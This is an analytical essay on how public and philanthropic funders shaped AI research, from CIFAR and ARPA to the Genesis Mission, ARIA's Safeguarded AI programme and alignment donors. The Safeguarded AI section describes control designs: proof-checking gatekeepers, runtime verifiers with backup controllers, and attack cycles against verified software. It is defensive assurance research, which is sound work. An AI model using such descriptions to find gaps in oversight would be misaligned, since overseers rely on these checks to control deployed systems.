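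CIFAR's programme gave Bengio, Hinton and LeCun a regular reason to meet, but it didn't introduce them all. LeCun had worked in Hinton's group in the 1980s, and the two published a book review together in 1988. CIFAR claims a larger role on its website, where Farrow (2019) writes in *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’* that the three "came together at CIFAR in 2004".

A 2015 *Toronto Star* article, quoted in ArnoldIT's *Neural Networks Finally Have Their Day*, says that all three researchers were likely to credit CIFAR with keeping neural network research alive. In Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019), Hinton said that without CIFAR, "I would never have moved here". Ontario had by then cancelled most of a $20 million commitment to the institute, so he had a reason to argue strongly for it. His statement was also about where the research happened. Neural networks might have lost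 very little if he had stayed in the United States, though Canada would have lost a great deal. Slides on the University of Toronto's governing council website credit both CIFAR and NSERC.

There is little independent evidence of CIFAR's influence. Understanding AI's history gives most of the credit to Hinton, to Li, and to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and doesn't mention CIFAR. The 2017 evaluation warns that CIFAR's effects are hard to isolate, because other funders pay for much of its members' relevant work. It also cites a survey in which members from all of CIFAR's programmes reported major changes in the direction of their research. The CIFAR influence they most often named was the quality of discussion at meetings (94%). That supports the idea that meetings matter, but members had good reason to praise a funder they hoped would renew their programme.

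Even with more CIFAR funding, a result like AlexNet could hardly have come much earlier, because Li's team released ImageNet in 2009 and the first competition took place in 2010. Researchers outside the programme were also succeeding with similar networks. In 2011 a Swiss laboratory trained them on graphics chips and won a contest to recognise German traffic signs, so somebody would probably have had a success like AlexNet's within a few years even without CIFAR.

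Even a short delay might have been expensive, though. If deep learning is worth $10 billion a year to society, having it one day sooner was worth about $27 million, more than five times the cost of the programme. CIFAR could have made an excellent investment while changing very little. (Someone who shares the worries about AI that Hinton has voiced since 2023 may not count an earlier arrival as a benefit.)

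### Judging a funder by its best bet

That calculation depends on the success of neural networks, which nobody knew about in 2004. To judge whether CIFAR's way of funding research is good, we would need to know what happened to everything else it funded.

Luck alone could produce a story like this one. If an institute runs 14 programmes, as CIFAR did in 2017, and each has a 1% chance of a spectacular success, the institute has a 13% chance of at least one. With 20 such institutes, the chance of at least one success among them is 94%. People would then write about the successful institute's patience and vision, even if the other 19 had been just as patient and had chosen their programmes in the same way.

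CIFAR's first programme also recruited Raymond Reiter and Hector Levesque, who worked on logic-based systems, the approach then in fashion. In its own timeline, CIFAR credits that programme with advances in computer vision and in knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts so that a computer can reason with them. Logic-based AI has had far less commercial success than neural networks, and people who praise CIFAR's foresight seldom mention it. In the 1980s the institute spread its money across rival approaches, which may be a better lesson for funders than backing only unfashionable ones.

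The later programme also had disappointments. Its proposal promised to explain how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. The research on the brain has produced nothing comparable to AlexNet. At a workshop in 2010, Hinton spoke about "transforming autoencoders", an early version of capsule networks, which are still not widely used. Hooker later used capsule networks as an example of an idea that may have been held back by unsuitable chips.

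It is harder to find out which of CIFAR's other programmes achieved little. The 2017 evaluation counts 36 contributions to "transformative social or technical innovation" across the institute over four years, based on CIFAR's own reports, but does not count the programmes that disappointed. In a survey it cites, 15% of members identified some social or economic impact from their research. That figure could be respectable for basic research, but judging it would require results from a comparable funder. A fair test would compare the outcomes of every programme CIFAR has started with those of the programmes it considered and turned down.

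CIFAR still runs the programme, now called Learning in Machines & Brains, and renewed it in 2025. One of its two directors works at Google DeepMind and one of its fellows at Anthropic, according to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*. The programme may well support good research, but the approach it rescued is no longer neglected. A funder who wanted to repeat the original bet would have to choose an approach that most of today's neural network researchers think will not work.

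The same budget might also buy less today. Paying for meetings was enough for CIFAR because its members already had salaries and could afford the equipment to test their ideas. AlexNet, for example, was trained on two gaming cards. If researchers now need thousands of chips to show that a neglected approach works, paying for meetings will not be enough.

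## How government programmes amplified booms and busts in AI

CIFAR's programme cost very little compared with what governments had already spent on AI. In the field's first few decades, AI researchers had almost nothing to sell, so they depended on public money, and a handful of officials decided much of what they worked on. At worst, those decisions followed a cycle in which officials asked the leading researchers what to fund, and the researchers recommended their own approach. The officials backed it heavily and promised results to justify the budget. When the results didn't arrive, officials lost faith in AI as a whole and cut funding for approaches that had never received much of it.

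An across-the-board funding cut does the most harm to the smallest approaches. Suppose an agency supports 200 researchers on a popular approach and 10 on a neglected one, then halves its funding for each. The popular approach still has 100 people, enough to hold conferences and train students, but the neglected one has five, perhaps at five different universities. A diversity index based on each approach's share of researchers would stay the same, even though the field may be about to lose the neglected approach.

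### ARPA and the symbolic school

In 1962 ARPA, now DARPA, opened an office for computing research. It gave large grants to MIT, Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford. AI researchers there mostly worked on symbolic AI, programs that manipulate explicit rules and symbols. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), one MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes an estimate that ARPA provided about 75% of US funding for AI in the ten years from 1964.

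The office's first director, J.C.R. Licklider, had taught at MIT. He gave MIT a great deal of money, returned there to run the project he had funded, and later went back to ARPA for a second term. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that ARPA supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review. He also credits the agency with spectacular early successes, including computer graphics and the beginnings of the internet. Concentrated funding benefited computing generally, even if it narrowed AI.

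AI research stayed narrow after the grants ended because the favoured universities had trained the people who taught the rest of the field. In a later Communications of the ACM column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. The major textbooks of the period covered only symbolic methods, and one from 1983 dismissed neural networks in two sentences.

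### What ended the money for neural networks

The US Office of Naval Research also funded neural networks, including the perceptron, an early one by Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell. When the Navy presented it to the press in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, which proved limits on what single-layer networks could do. For example, such networks are bad at telling whether a figure is all in one piece. In the usual story, the book ended funding for neural networks for more than a decade.

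Olazaran's interviews suggest that money for neural networks had run short before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, told him that the office's grants were around $40,000–50,000, while ARPA could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to raise more "well before" the book appeared. Two other American groups had already given up on neural networks. Rosenblatt, who died in 1971, then lost more of his funding because of a 1969 law that limited the military to research with a direct military use, according to a colleague at Cornell.

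The book did matter, though. Minsky and Papert said they wrote it partly because neural networks were drawing money and effort into work they thought misguided. Their proofs covered only networks with one layer, and their view that deeper ones had poor prospects was an intuitive judgement, but many readers took the book as a verdict on the whole approach. Minsky said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those".

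Olazaran argues that this reading of the book helped to legitimise symbolic AI, which ARPA was funding. But he starts from the view that rhetoric and allies settle scientific disputes, and that the winner's technical superiority can't explain the result, which leaves little room for the possibility that funders judged well given what they knew. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. He was probably right, given how much computing power AlexNet needed forty years later. ARPA's more serious mistake may have been to spend so little on research into training deeper networks, which would have cost much less than building a giant perceptron.

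### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, the British government's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician and expert on fluid dynamics, to review AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. He approved of research on industrial automation and of computer studies of the brain, but was scathing about attempts to join the two in a general science of intelligent machines, especially through robots.

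Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) examined Lighthill's papers and found that the council had suggested a direction to him before he started. If Haigh is right, officials wanted to cut one laboratory's funding and then looked for advice that would support them, so broken promises weren't the immediate cause of the cuts.

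The council published the report in 1973, and British cuts followed, mainly in robotics. The US defence department then set up its own panel, and DARPA moved money out of robotics towards work with a clearer military purpose. This hurt SRI, a Californian research institute that had committed itself to a mobile robot. Yet the National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, although officials demanded more reports and more tangible results. DARPA's AI funding may therefore have become even more concentrated in a few institutions.

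Haigh goes further and argues that the "first AI winter" of the 1970s never happened. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, much faster than membership of its parent society. This is good evidence that interest in AI kept growing. It is weaker evidence about research funding, since people can join a society while their laboratories lose grants, and it doesn't show how many approaches survived.

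The Lighthill report may have helped some minority approaches. Olazaran notes that it gave research resembling neural networks as much attention as symbolic AI, and Lighthill thought such work could succeed if it stayed close to psychology and neurobiology. Cutting a dominant laboratory's funding can make a field more diverse if the money goes to its rivals.

Britain partly reversed course within a decade. In 1982 two reviewers recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities for AI. One of them, Roger Needham, had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973. Lighthill claimed that his report had helped Edinburgh's AI research to flourish by moving Michie aside, but he was not a neutral judge.

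### The race with Japan

The next boom centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In October 1981 Japan's industry ministry launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers that would understand ordinary language and reason from stored knowledge. Its designers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the answers.

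Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading advocate of expert systems, campaigned to persuade Americans that Japan would overtake them unless the government invested heavily. He knew the subject as well as anyone, but he also co-founded three companies in the field. The American, British and European governments responded with programmes of their own.

| Programme | Planned spending | Main bets in AI | What followed |
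|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1981) | $850 million over ten years | Logic programming on parallel computers, natural language | Working machines that found little commercial use |
| Strategic Computing (US, 1983) | $1 billion over ten years | Expert systems, speech, vision and faster computers | Good progress in speech, but DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle in 1987 |
| Alvey (UK, 1983) | £350 million over five years, including about £200 million of public money | Knowledge-based systems, within a wider computing programme | No successor on the same scale |
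| ESPRIT (European Community, 1984) | About 1.5 billion ecus in the first phase, half of it public | Knowledge-based systems, within a wider computing programme | Further phases until 1998 |

The governments' fears were more alike than their research plans. Japan built machines for logic programming, while DARPA wanted an automated co-pilot, a battle management system and a self-driving vehicle. Alvey and ESPRIT also paid for chips and software engineering, so much of their work had nothing to do with AI. But the AI research in all four programmes was based on the assumption that computers would become intelligent by reasoning over knowledge that people had written down. Three of the programmes were reactions to the first, so their shared approach was much weaker evidence for that assumption than four independent decisions would have been.

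Strategic Computing also relied on existing methods being ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. US federal funding for AI, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share for applied research rose from 58% to 69%. About 60% of the programme's money went to industry. More than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

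According to the National Research Council, the programme also attracted a great deal of private investment. This crowding in favoured the approach that was already popular. Companies sold expert systems and expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. At a conference in 1984, the Yale researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the military vehicles failed, Japan gave up, the start-ups closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He called it unlikely, but much of it happened within a few years.

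Governments caused only part of the collapse. The computer maker DEC said its best-known expert system and a related one saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining such systems. Few other companies could afford that. Cheaper general-purpose workstations also destroyed the market for Lisp machines. The boom would probably have ended badly even without Strategic Computing, though it might have been smaller.

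DARPA lost interest in AI and moved on to high-performance computing for tasks such as weather modelling. It cut its funding for basic AI research from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988. Agencies outside defence raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, so the federal total barely changed. Those agencies had their own budgets and reasons for funding AI, which partly protected the field from DARPA's cuts. The protection may not have lasted. These figures stop in 1988, and DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for basic AI research among other things, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996.

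Haigh accepts that this second winter was real and lasted about two decades, at least in Britain and the United States. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### How minority approaches survived

DARPA sometimes supported the approach that later succeeded. In 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, it began spending $3 million a year on speech recognition. James and Janet Baker, two doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon, pioneered statistical methods that used patterns such as how often one word follows another. Sutton later cited the speech recognition research as an example of such methods beating built-in human knowledge.

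After five years DARPA ended the programme amid a dispute over whether it had met its targets. The Bakers moved to IBM, which kept working on the problem, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. DARPA gave the company contracts from 1986, and in 1997 Dragon released a popular dictation program. The statistical approach survived because IBM paid for it when the government would not, and DARPA later funded work that investors might have found too slow.

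The National Research Council concludes from this case that funders should support competing approaches, including some outside the mainstream. It also describes how, from the 1980s, DARPA and the US standards agency tested speech systems every year on the same tasks. This sensible reform led every team to quickly adopt the most successful techniques, which reached products sooner, but it may also have narrowed the range of approaches.

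Neural networks survived the 1970s largely outside the institutions ARPA favoured. Researchers such as Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan kept developing them, as did a few Americans, often within neuroscience or psychology. Later work went under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", and CIFAR eventually brought some of these researchers together. Funders in several countries and disciplines could keep an approach alive after the richest funder had dropped it.

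### The Genesis Mission and sovereign models

The US government's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to use AI to speed up research in other sciences. In July 2026 more than 15 agencies committed over $5 billion to it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

The first large awards, worth over $320 million, paid for a shared computing platform, scientific AI models, automated laboratories and better datasets, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). In July 2026 the department chose another 278 projects. Skinner (2026) reports that universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for using AI to develop nuclear reactors, according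 to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). The National Science Foundation is adding $400 million over four years for 20 laboratories that AI can program remotely, and $183 million for data.

These programmes fund many subjects that AI firms have little reason to study, such as rare childhood cancers and the origin of nuclear debris. But none of these sums is set aside for a new approach to AI itself. The White House lists 18 scientific challenges, and the methods it names are mostly ones that firms also use, such as AI agents and foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks). Three of the challenges would use models with known physics built in, which is a modest departure from those methods. Another would develop more efficient chips for AI, which might help approaches that are poorly suited to today's chips. The Genesis Mission therefore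 probably broadens the subjects of AI research but does little to diversify its methods.

The exact share of public AI funding that goes to approaches firms already pursue can't be calculated, because agencies don't classify grants by approach. SCSP (2024), an American think tank, found federal AI spending hard to track even by programme. Judging by what agencies have itemised, the share is very large.

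Companies also help shape the work. Teams applying for the larger energy department awards needed partners from both industry and a national laboratory, according to Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. That is about eight times the $293 million the energy department offered in its call for projects. Free access to the best commercial models is valuable to a chemist but gives her little reason to try a different kind of AI.

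Other governments are paying for their own language models, mostly to depend less on foreign companies. Switzerland's Apertus, a public model from 2025, covers many more languages than most commercial models and has openly documented training data, but it is still a transformer. The Technology Innovation Institute, funded by Abu Dhabi's government, has experimented more with architecture. Its Falcon Mamba model of 2024 used no attention, and its Falcon-H1 models of 2025 combine attention with a modern relative of recurrent networks. Firms such as Nvidia build similar hybrids, so even the hybrid approach is not neglected.

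### Whether the cycle is returning

The Genesis Mission shares some features with earlier programmes that amplified booms and busts. The White House wants it to double America's research output, and officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. If research output hasn't doubled in ten years, a future Congress could call the mission a failure even if many of its projects succeed. The mission may also take money from other research. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), its head, Darío Gil, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

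But firms now far outspend the whole federal government on AI, whereas ARPA once paid for most American AI research. If officials in Washington lost faith in AI, that alone could no longer end a boom. Strategic Computing also needed fundamental advances to meet its goals, whereas much of the Genesis Mission applies models that already work.

The greater danger now is that public funders will cut AI research when companies do. If investors lost confidence in language models, companies would cut their research, and a government that had backed the same approach might do so too, just when alternatives most needed support. In 1988 the civilian agencies made up for DARPA's cuts because they had decided separately what to do about AI. The Genesis Mission ties more than 15 agencies to one programme, which could make them more likely to cut funding at the same time.

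## ARIA's Safeguarded AI and other ARPA-style AI programmes

Unlike the Genesis Mission, Britain's Safeguarded AI programme set out to fund a different way of building AI systems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder modelled on DARPA, gave the programme £59 million and put the software engineer David Dalrymple in charge. He proposed to let a powerful AI run a system such as a power grid only after a computer had checked a proof that it would do so safely. By late 2026 ARIA had cancelled the work on training such an AI and redirected its applications work towards proofs about ordinary software, where other groups were also making quick progress with AI.

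### The 2024 design

Companies mostly check AI models by testing them. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, argued that tests give too little assurance. Suppose a model answers 10,000 test questions without one dangerous answer. If users' questions resemble the tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 answers will be dangerous. But users may phrase a request in a way that no tester tried, or connect the model to other software, and the figure doesn't cover those cases. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee for every situation within a stated range:

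P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p, for every C in I

Here C is a possible starting situation, I is the set of all situations that engineers consider plausible, and p is the highest risk they will accept.

For a power grid, engineers would first write a mathematical model of how demand changes and how equipment fails. AI assistants would help by reading technical papers and suggesting equations. Human experts would review every change, as programmers review each other's code. The model could include known odds, and ranges for things whose odds are unknown.

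The engineers would then write a safety specification. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing. Groups of affected people would help decide how much risk was acceptable.

Next, the engineers would retrain a copy of a leading AI model as a specialised grid controller. When they found a situation where the controller broke the specification, they would add it to the training. A second AI would search for a proof that the controller met the specification in every situation the grid model allowed. Nobody would have to trust either AI, because a small, formally verified program would check each step of the proof. If the check failed, the controller would not be used. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

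Checks could continue while the controller is running. In one version, a verifier must confirm before each action that a simple backup controller could still bring the grid to a safe state. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over.

The gatekeeper would rely on the leading firms' models to write equations, find proofs and become controllers. The plan was an alternative to giving everyone a general-purpose chatbot, but it departed much less from the technology inside chatbots. A supporter's post, *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* (davidad is Dalrymple's nickname), nevertheless called the plan "the most credible alternative to scaled transformers".

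Dalrymple also hoped to change how rival governments and companies behaved. In a simple game-theory model, Dalrymple assumed that these rivals expected AI with such guarantees to need 30 years of research and to be worth 3% as much as unrestricted AI, so none would agree to wait for it. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, cooperating would become rational for each of them if the others cooperated too. Much of the programme's hoped-for benefit therefore depended on an agreement that ARIA had no power to make.

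### Why others had stayed away

Dalrymple wrote that very little research effort went into guarantees of this kind, even within AI safety, because most people thought them impossible or impractical. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2025 web page about the programme, repeats the claim. Neither document gives figures for researchers or funding. The claim is believable for AI that acts in the physical world but would be wrong for formal verification as a whole, which computer scientists had studied for decades.

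That firms expect an approach to fail is an awkward reason to fund it, because they may be right. Dalrymple responded by building the programme around the objections and planning a demonstration to answer each one.

One objection to the programme was that nobody can state mathematically what "safe" means in the real world. ARIA would pay for a language and software that people such as grid engineers could use to write such definitions. Dalrymple also limited the problem by choosing applications that scientists already understood, could measure well and could predict in principle. A power grid might qualify, but a chatbot that gives marriage advice almost certainly wouldn't. This approach is reasonable, but it means the programme wouldn't guarantee the safety of the general-purpose systems that most people use.

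Even a good model of a grid can be wrong. Suppose engineers prove that the risk of harm is at most 1 in 10,000 if their model is right. If there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important, and the risk is 10% in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in 200, or fifty times the proven limit. A stricter proof would hardly reduce the overall risk. Dalrymple's design included human audits and software that watches for data that don't fit the model. These should make a serious omission less likely, but nobody can prove that there isn't one.

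Dalrymple quoted Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* and said that ARIA should supply only a language, in which AI systems and experts would write the models together. Readers of the essay might also see the plan as a return to symbolic AI, but it differs from the expert systems of the 1980s, whose developers had to collect every rule by hand.

The remaining objections were economic. Training an AI to meet a specification might cost too much, so ARIA planned to demonstrate in simulation a controller that had proven limits and also outperformed ordinary controllers. Buyers might still prefer mainstream AI, so the last part of the programme aimed to put at least one such system into real use.

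A method for training AI to reliably follow any specification would also help someone with a harmful one. Dalrymple therefore wanted a single institution to do the training work in secret, with strong security and a board whose only duty was to ensure that the benefits to humanity outweighed the risks.

### The change of plan

In 2025 ARIA invited applications for a single £18 million grant to run the whole machine-learning part of the programme, with a deadline of 1 October. It had already paid a few teams to prepare proposals over three and a half months, according to ARIA's archive of funding calls. It cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline.

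Dalrymple explained why in an interview that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, matched his impression. He now thought firms would soon supply many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. He told two colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. One colleague, the chief technology officer, suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed during a call.

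ARIA later also cancelled the main phase of its work on physical systems but let the preparatory projects finish. The plan had assumed that developers might not openly release the riskiest general-purpose AI, which would have given gatekeepers an obvious role, but ARIA now considers that assumption false.

Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. That May, she set out a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which moved the £18 million into tools for formal verification and made cybersecurity the first application. She wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

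| Objection | Demonstration planned in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can specify real-world safety | A language and software for models, specifications and proofs | Continuing, with more money |
| Training AI to meet a specification would cost too much | A controller with proven limits that beats ordinary ones in a simulation | Cancelled |
| Nobody would use the result | A system in real use, for example in energy or transport | Replaced for now by cybersecurity projects |

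ARIA has therefore dropped its planned tests of whether AI controllers with proofs can compete with ordinary AI. Uncertainty about this was probably the main reason that firms doubted the approach. If nobody else runs those tests, the programme could meet its new goals without establishing whether such controllers can compete.

The new tools are meant for large groups of AI agents, whereas existing proof software suits people working on text files. Ammann's platform would store programs and proofs as structured data, so many agents could work on their own copies and merge the results later. It would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and agents could add a new fact without rechecking everything else. People would still have to judge whether the specifications were right, so the programme also funds tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and unexpected cases.

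### Awards and results

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, seven of which had closed by August 2026. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics that helps researchers combine models written in different styles. ARIA offered £14.2 million for the software platform and its interfaces and expected to fund three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). ARIA also chose six teams to study social and legal questions, such as how to combine different people's views about acceptable risk.

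Nine teams worked on applications under the original plan, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, at the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business and built mathematical models of their supply chains. This was useful preparation, but the next phase was cancelled, so ARIA won't learn from these projects whether a drug company would trust a certified AI to manage its deliveries.

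The cybersecurity work began with ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals. It describes the labour that proofs have traditionally required as the main obstacle. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system, which is fewer than 350 lines per person per year. The call also cites a precedent for the benefits, DARPA's HACMS programme (2012–2017), in which researchers built verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers couldn't break into.

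ARIA plans for teams of typically two to four people to work in eight-week cycles. Each team will spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, and a separate team will then attack it for a week. The final week is for reviewing the attacks and choosing the next target. The attacks are included because a proof can't show that the specification was incomplete or that an assumption about the hardware was false.

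Each team can budget an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. Eight cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so a team could spend up to £1.6 million on computing, about half of a typical grant of £2.5–3.5 million. Much of that money will presumably go to the firms whose models the teams use.

ARIA eventually chose eight projects and gave them £22 million. Their targets include software to contain AI agents, as well as code that runs on millions of Android phones. A team that started in September would have finished its first cycle only in late October, so it is too early to judge the results.

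### Whether the approach is still neglected

Firms and other outside groups have made rapid progress on proofs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs that a computer could check. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann's letter in SoTA Letters, describes more recent work on zlib, a widely used file-compression program. The organisation behind the proof language Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

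In a 2025 test that ARIA cites, researchers gave ordinary AI models 12,504 specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean. They did this without the specialised training that the £18 million grant would have paid for.

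The zlib team finished before ARIA chose any of its cybersecurity teams, so ARIA's new projects are not the first to use ordinary AI models on software that people rely on. But one compression library is a tiny part of that software, and Ammann writes in the same letter that formal methods are still a specialist's tool and not standard in industry.

ARIA's call mentions growing interest and investment in AI for formal verification of software, so the field is no longer a clear case of neglect. Arrow's argument implies that firms still have little reason to pay for proofs about shared software such as zlib, even though their models make such proofs cheaper. ARIA can contribute by paying for those proofs, testing whether they withstand attack and helping organisations install the verified software.

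The original idea looks more neglected. A proof about a power grid needs a model of weather, machines and human behaviour as well as code, and firms' progress on software doesn't produce such a model. ARIA's theorists are still working on languages for these models. Ammann wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices when the tools are ready, but the programme ends in late 2027, so there may not be time.

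### Flexibility or a pull towards what firms do

Cancelling the £18 million grant was probably a good decision as far as finding proofs is concerned. To illustrate with invented percentages, if firms would have done 80% of the planned work anyway, the grant would have added only £3.6 million of research. If firms would do just 30% of the work on an open-source platform, the same £18 million would add £12.6 million there. Dalrymple's forecast has held up well, and he acted on it even though applicants were already writing their proposals. A science agency that had appointed a panel would probably have found it easier to choose a winner than to cancel the grant.

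ARIA (2026) says that limited terms force its directors to cut projects that aren't working. Here the director cut work that hadn't started, because it no longer seemed necessary. Dropping unnecessary work may be even more useful for a funder trying to complement firms, because firms can change what is neglected within a year.

The argument is weaker for the rest of the cancelled work. The grant was also meant to pay for training controllers whose safety others could prove, inside an institution that put public benefit before profit. Better commercial models make this training easier but give firms little reason to do it. ARIA could have kept a smaller grant for this part.

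The move to cybersecurity looks more like a shift towards work that attracts companies. ARIA chose it because the need is urgent and results come quickly, and companies look for both. DARPA's HACMS programme had also produced impressive results in the field, which makes it a safer choice than a certified power grid. ARIA may have valued the security work more because attackers are using AI as well. But the programme began with an approach most people thought impossible, and it now spends £22 million on one that DARPA had shown to work in principle a decade earlier.

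Kathleen Fisher's influence may explain part of this shift. She ran HACMS and became ARIA's chief executive in early 2026. In Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025), the reporter expected questions about a move towards defence research. Dalrymple cancelled the grant before Fisher arrived, but he had already cited HACMS when he suggested cybersecurity as a first demonstration.

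ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned in September 2026 after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest over his new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). He resigned about a year after the cancellation, so his resignation is poor evidence that Anthropic influenced the programme, but it shows how hard it can be for a funder to stay independent of the firms whose choices it is meant to correct when both want to hire the same people.

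ARIA's heavy reliance on its directors also puts its programmes at risk of interruption. ARIA's website listed Ammann as director in October 2026, but in November, when the programme had about a year left, the site's list of the team included no director.

### Other ARPA-style programmes

DARPA funds several kinds of AI research intended to offer more assurance than ordinary testing. Its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme supports systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, for military uses where commanders need to know when to trust a machine. A newer programme, AI Quantified, funds mathematical methods for predicting what a model can and can't do. Firms also combine neural networks with logic, as in AlphaProof, but mostly in subjects such as mathematics where a computer can check the answer. DARPA has more reason to fund work on robots and vehicles,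 where no such check exists and few customers would pay for the extra certainty.

ARIA's Scaling Compute programme addresses the hardware lottery more directly. It has £42 million to look for technologies that could cut the cost of AI computing by a factor of 1,000, including machines that use physical processes to do calculations that digital chips do step by step. Chip companies spend far more, but mainly on improving hardware for today's methods. Given Hooker's estimate of what a new chip costs, ARIA's budget can pay for experiments and prototypes but not for bringing several designs to market. The programme could still miss approaches such as capsule networks if its engineers judge new hardware only by how cheaply it runs transformers.

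SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, comes closest to funding rivals to today's leading models. Its Next Frontier AI competition invites teams to build European AI laboratories around new ideas instead of copying American ones. SPRIND typically runs such competitions in stages and drops some teams after each. A firm that already sells a successful model has less reason to pay for a possible replacement, as Arrow's argument about monopolists suggests.

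Deciding which teams to drop is difficult because small early tests can make a good approach look weaker than it is. A jury that wants the laboratories to become successful companies may also prefer designs that private investors would soon have funded anyway. SPRIND could guard against this by keeping at least one team whose approach investors have turned down.

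## Philanthropic grants for neglected alignment approaches

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. AI companies do a lot of it, because a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell, but they mostly study the kind of model they already have. Donors don't depend on customers or votes, so they could fund ideas that seem too slow or too strange to companies and governments. But a few people provide most of the money, and many of them have ties to the companies whose research gaps they might fill.

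### A small circle of donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimates that it gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. These sums include policy work and training as well as research. The same rough estimates put Coefficient's share of the listed funders' money at nearly three-quarters in 2025 and about 56% in 2026. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given to all causes came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

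More funders help a neglected approach only if they judge projects independently. Suppose each of five funders has a 30% chance of liking an unusual project. The project has an 83% chance of finding at least one backer if they judge it independently, but only a 30% chance if four of them follow the fifth.

Donors' choices overlap. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, raised more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund backed by leading AI companies among its main supporters. The overlap may reflect the quality of FAR.AI's work, but a group that one of these funders turned down might find the others just as hard to persuade.

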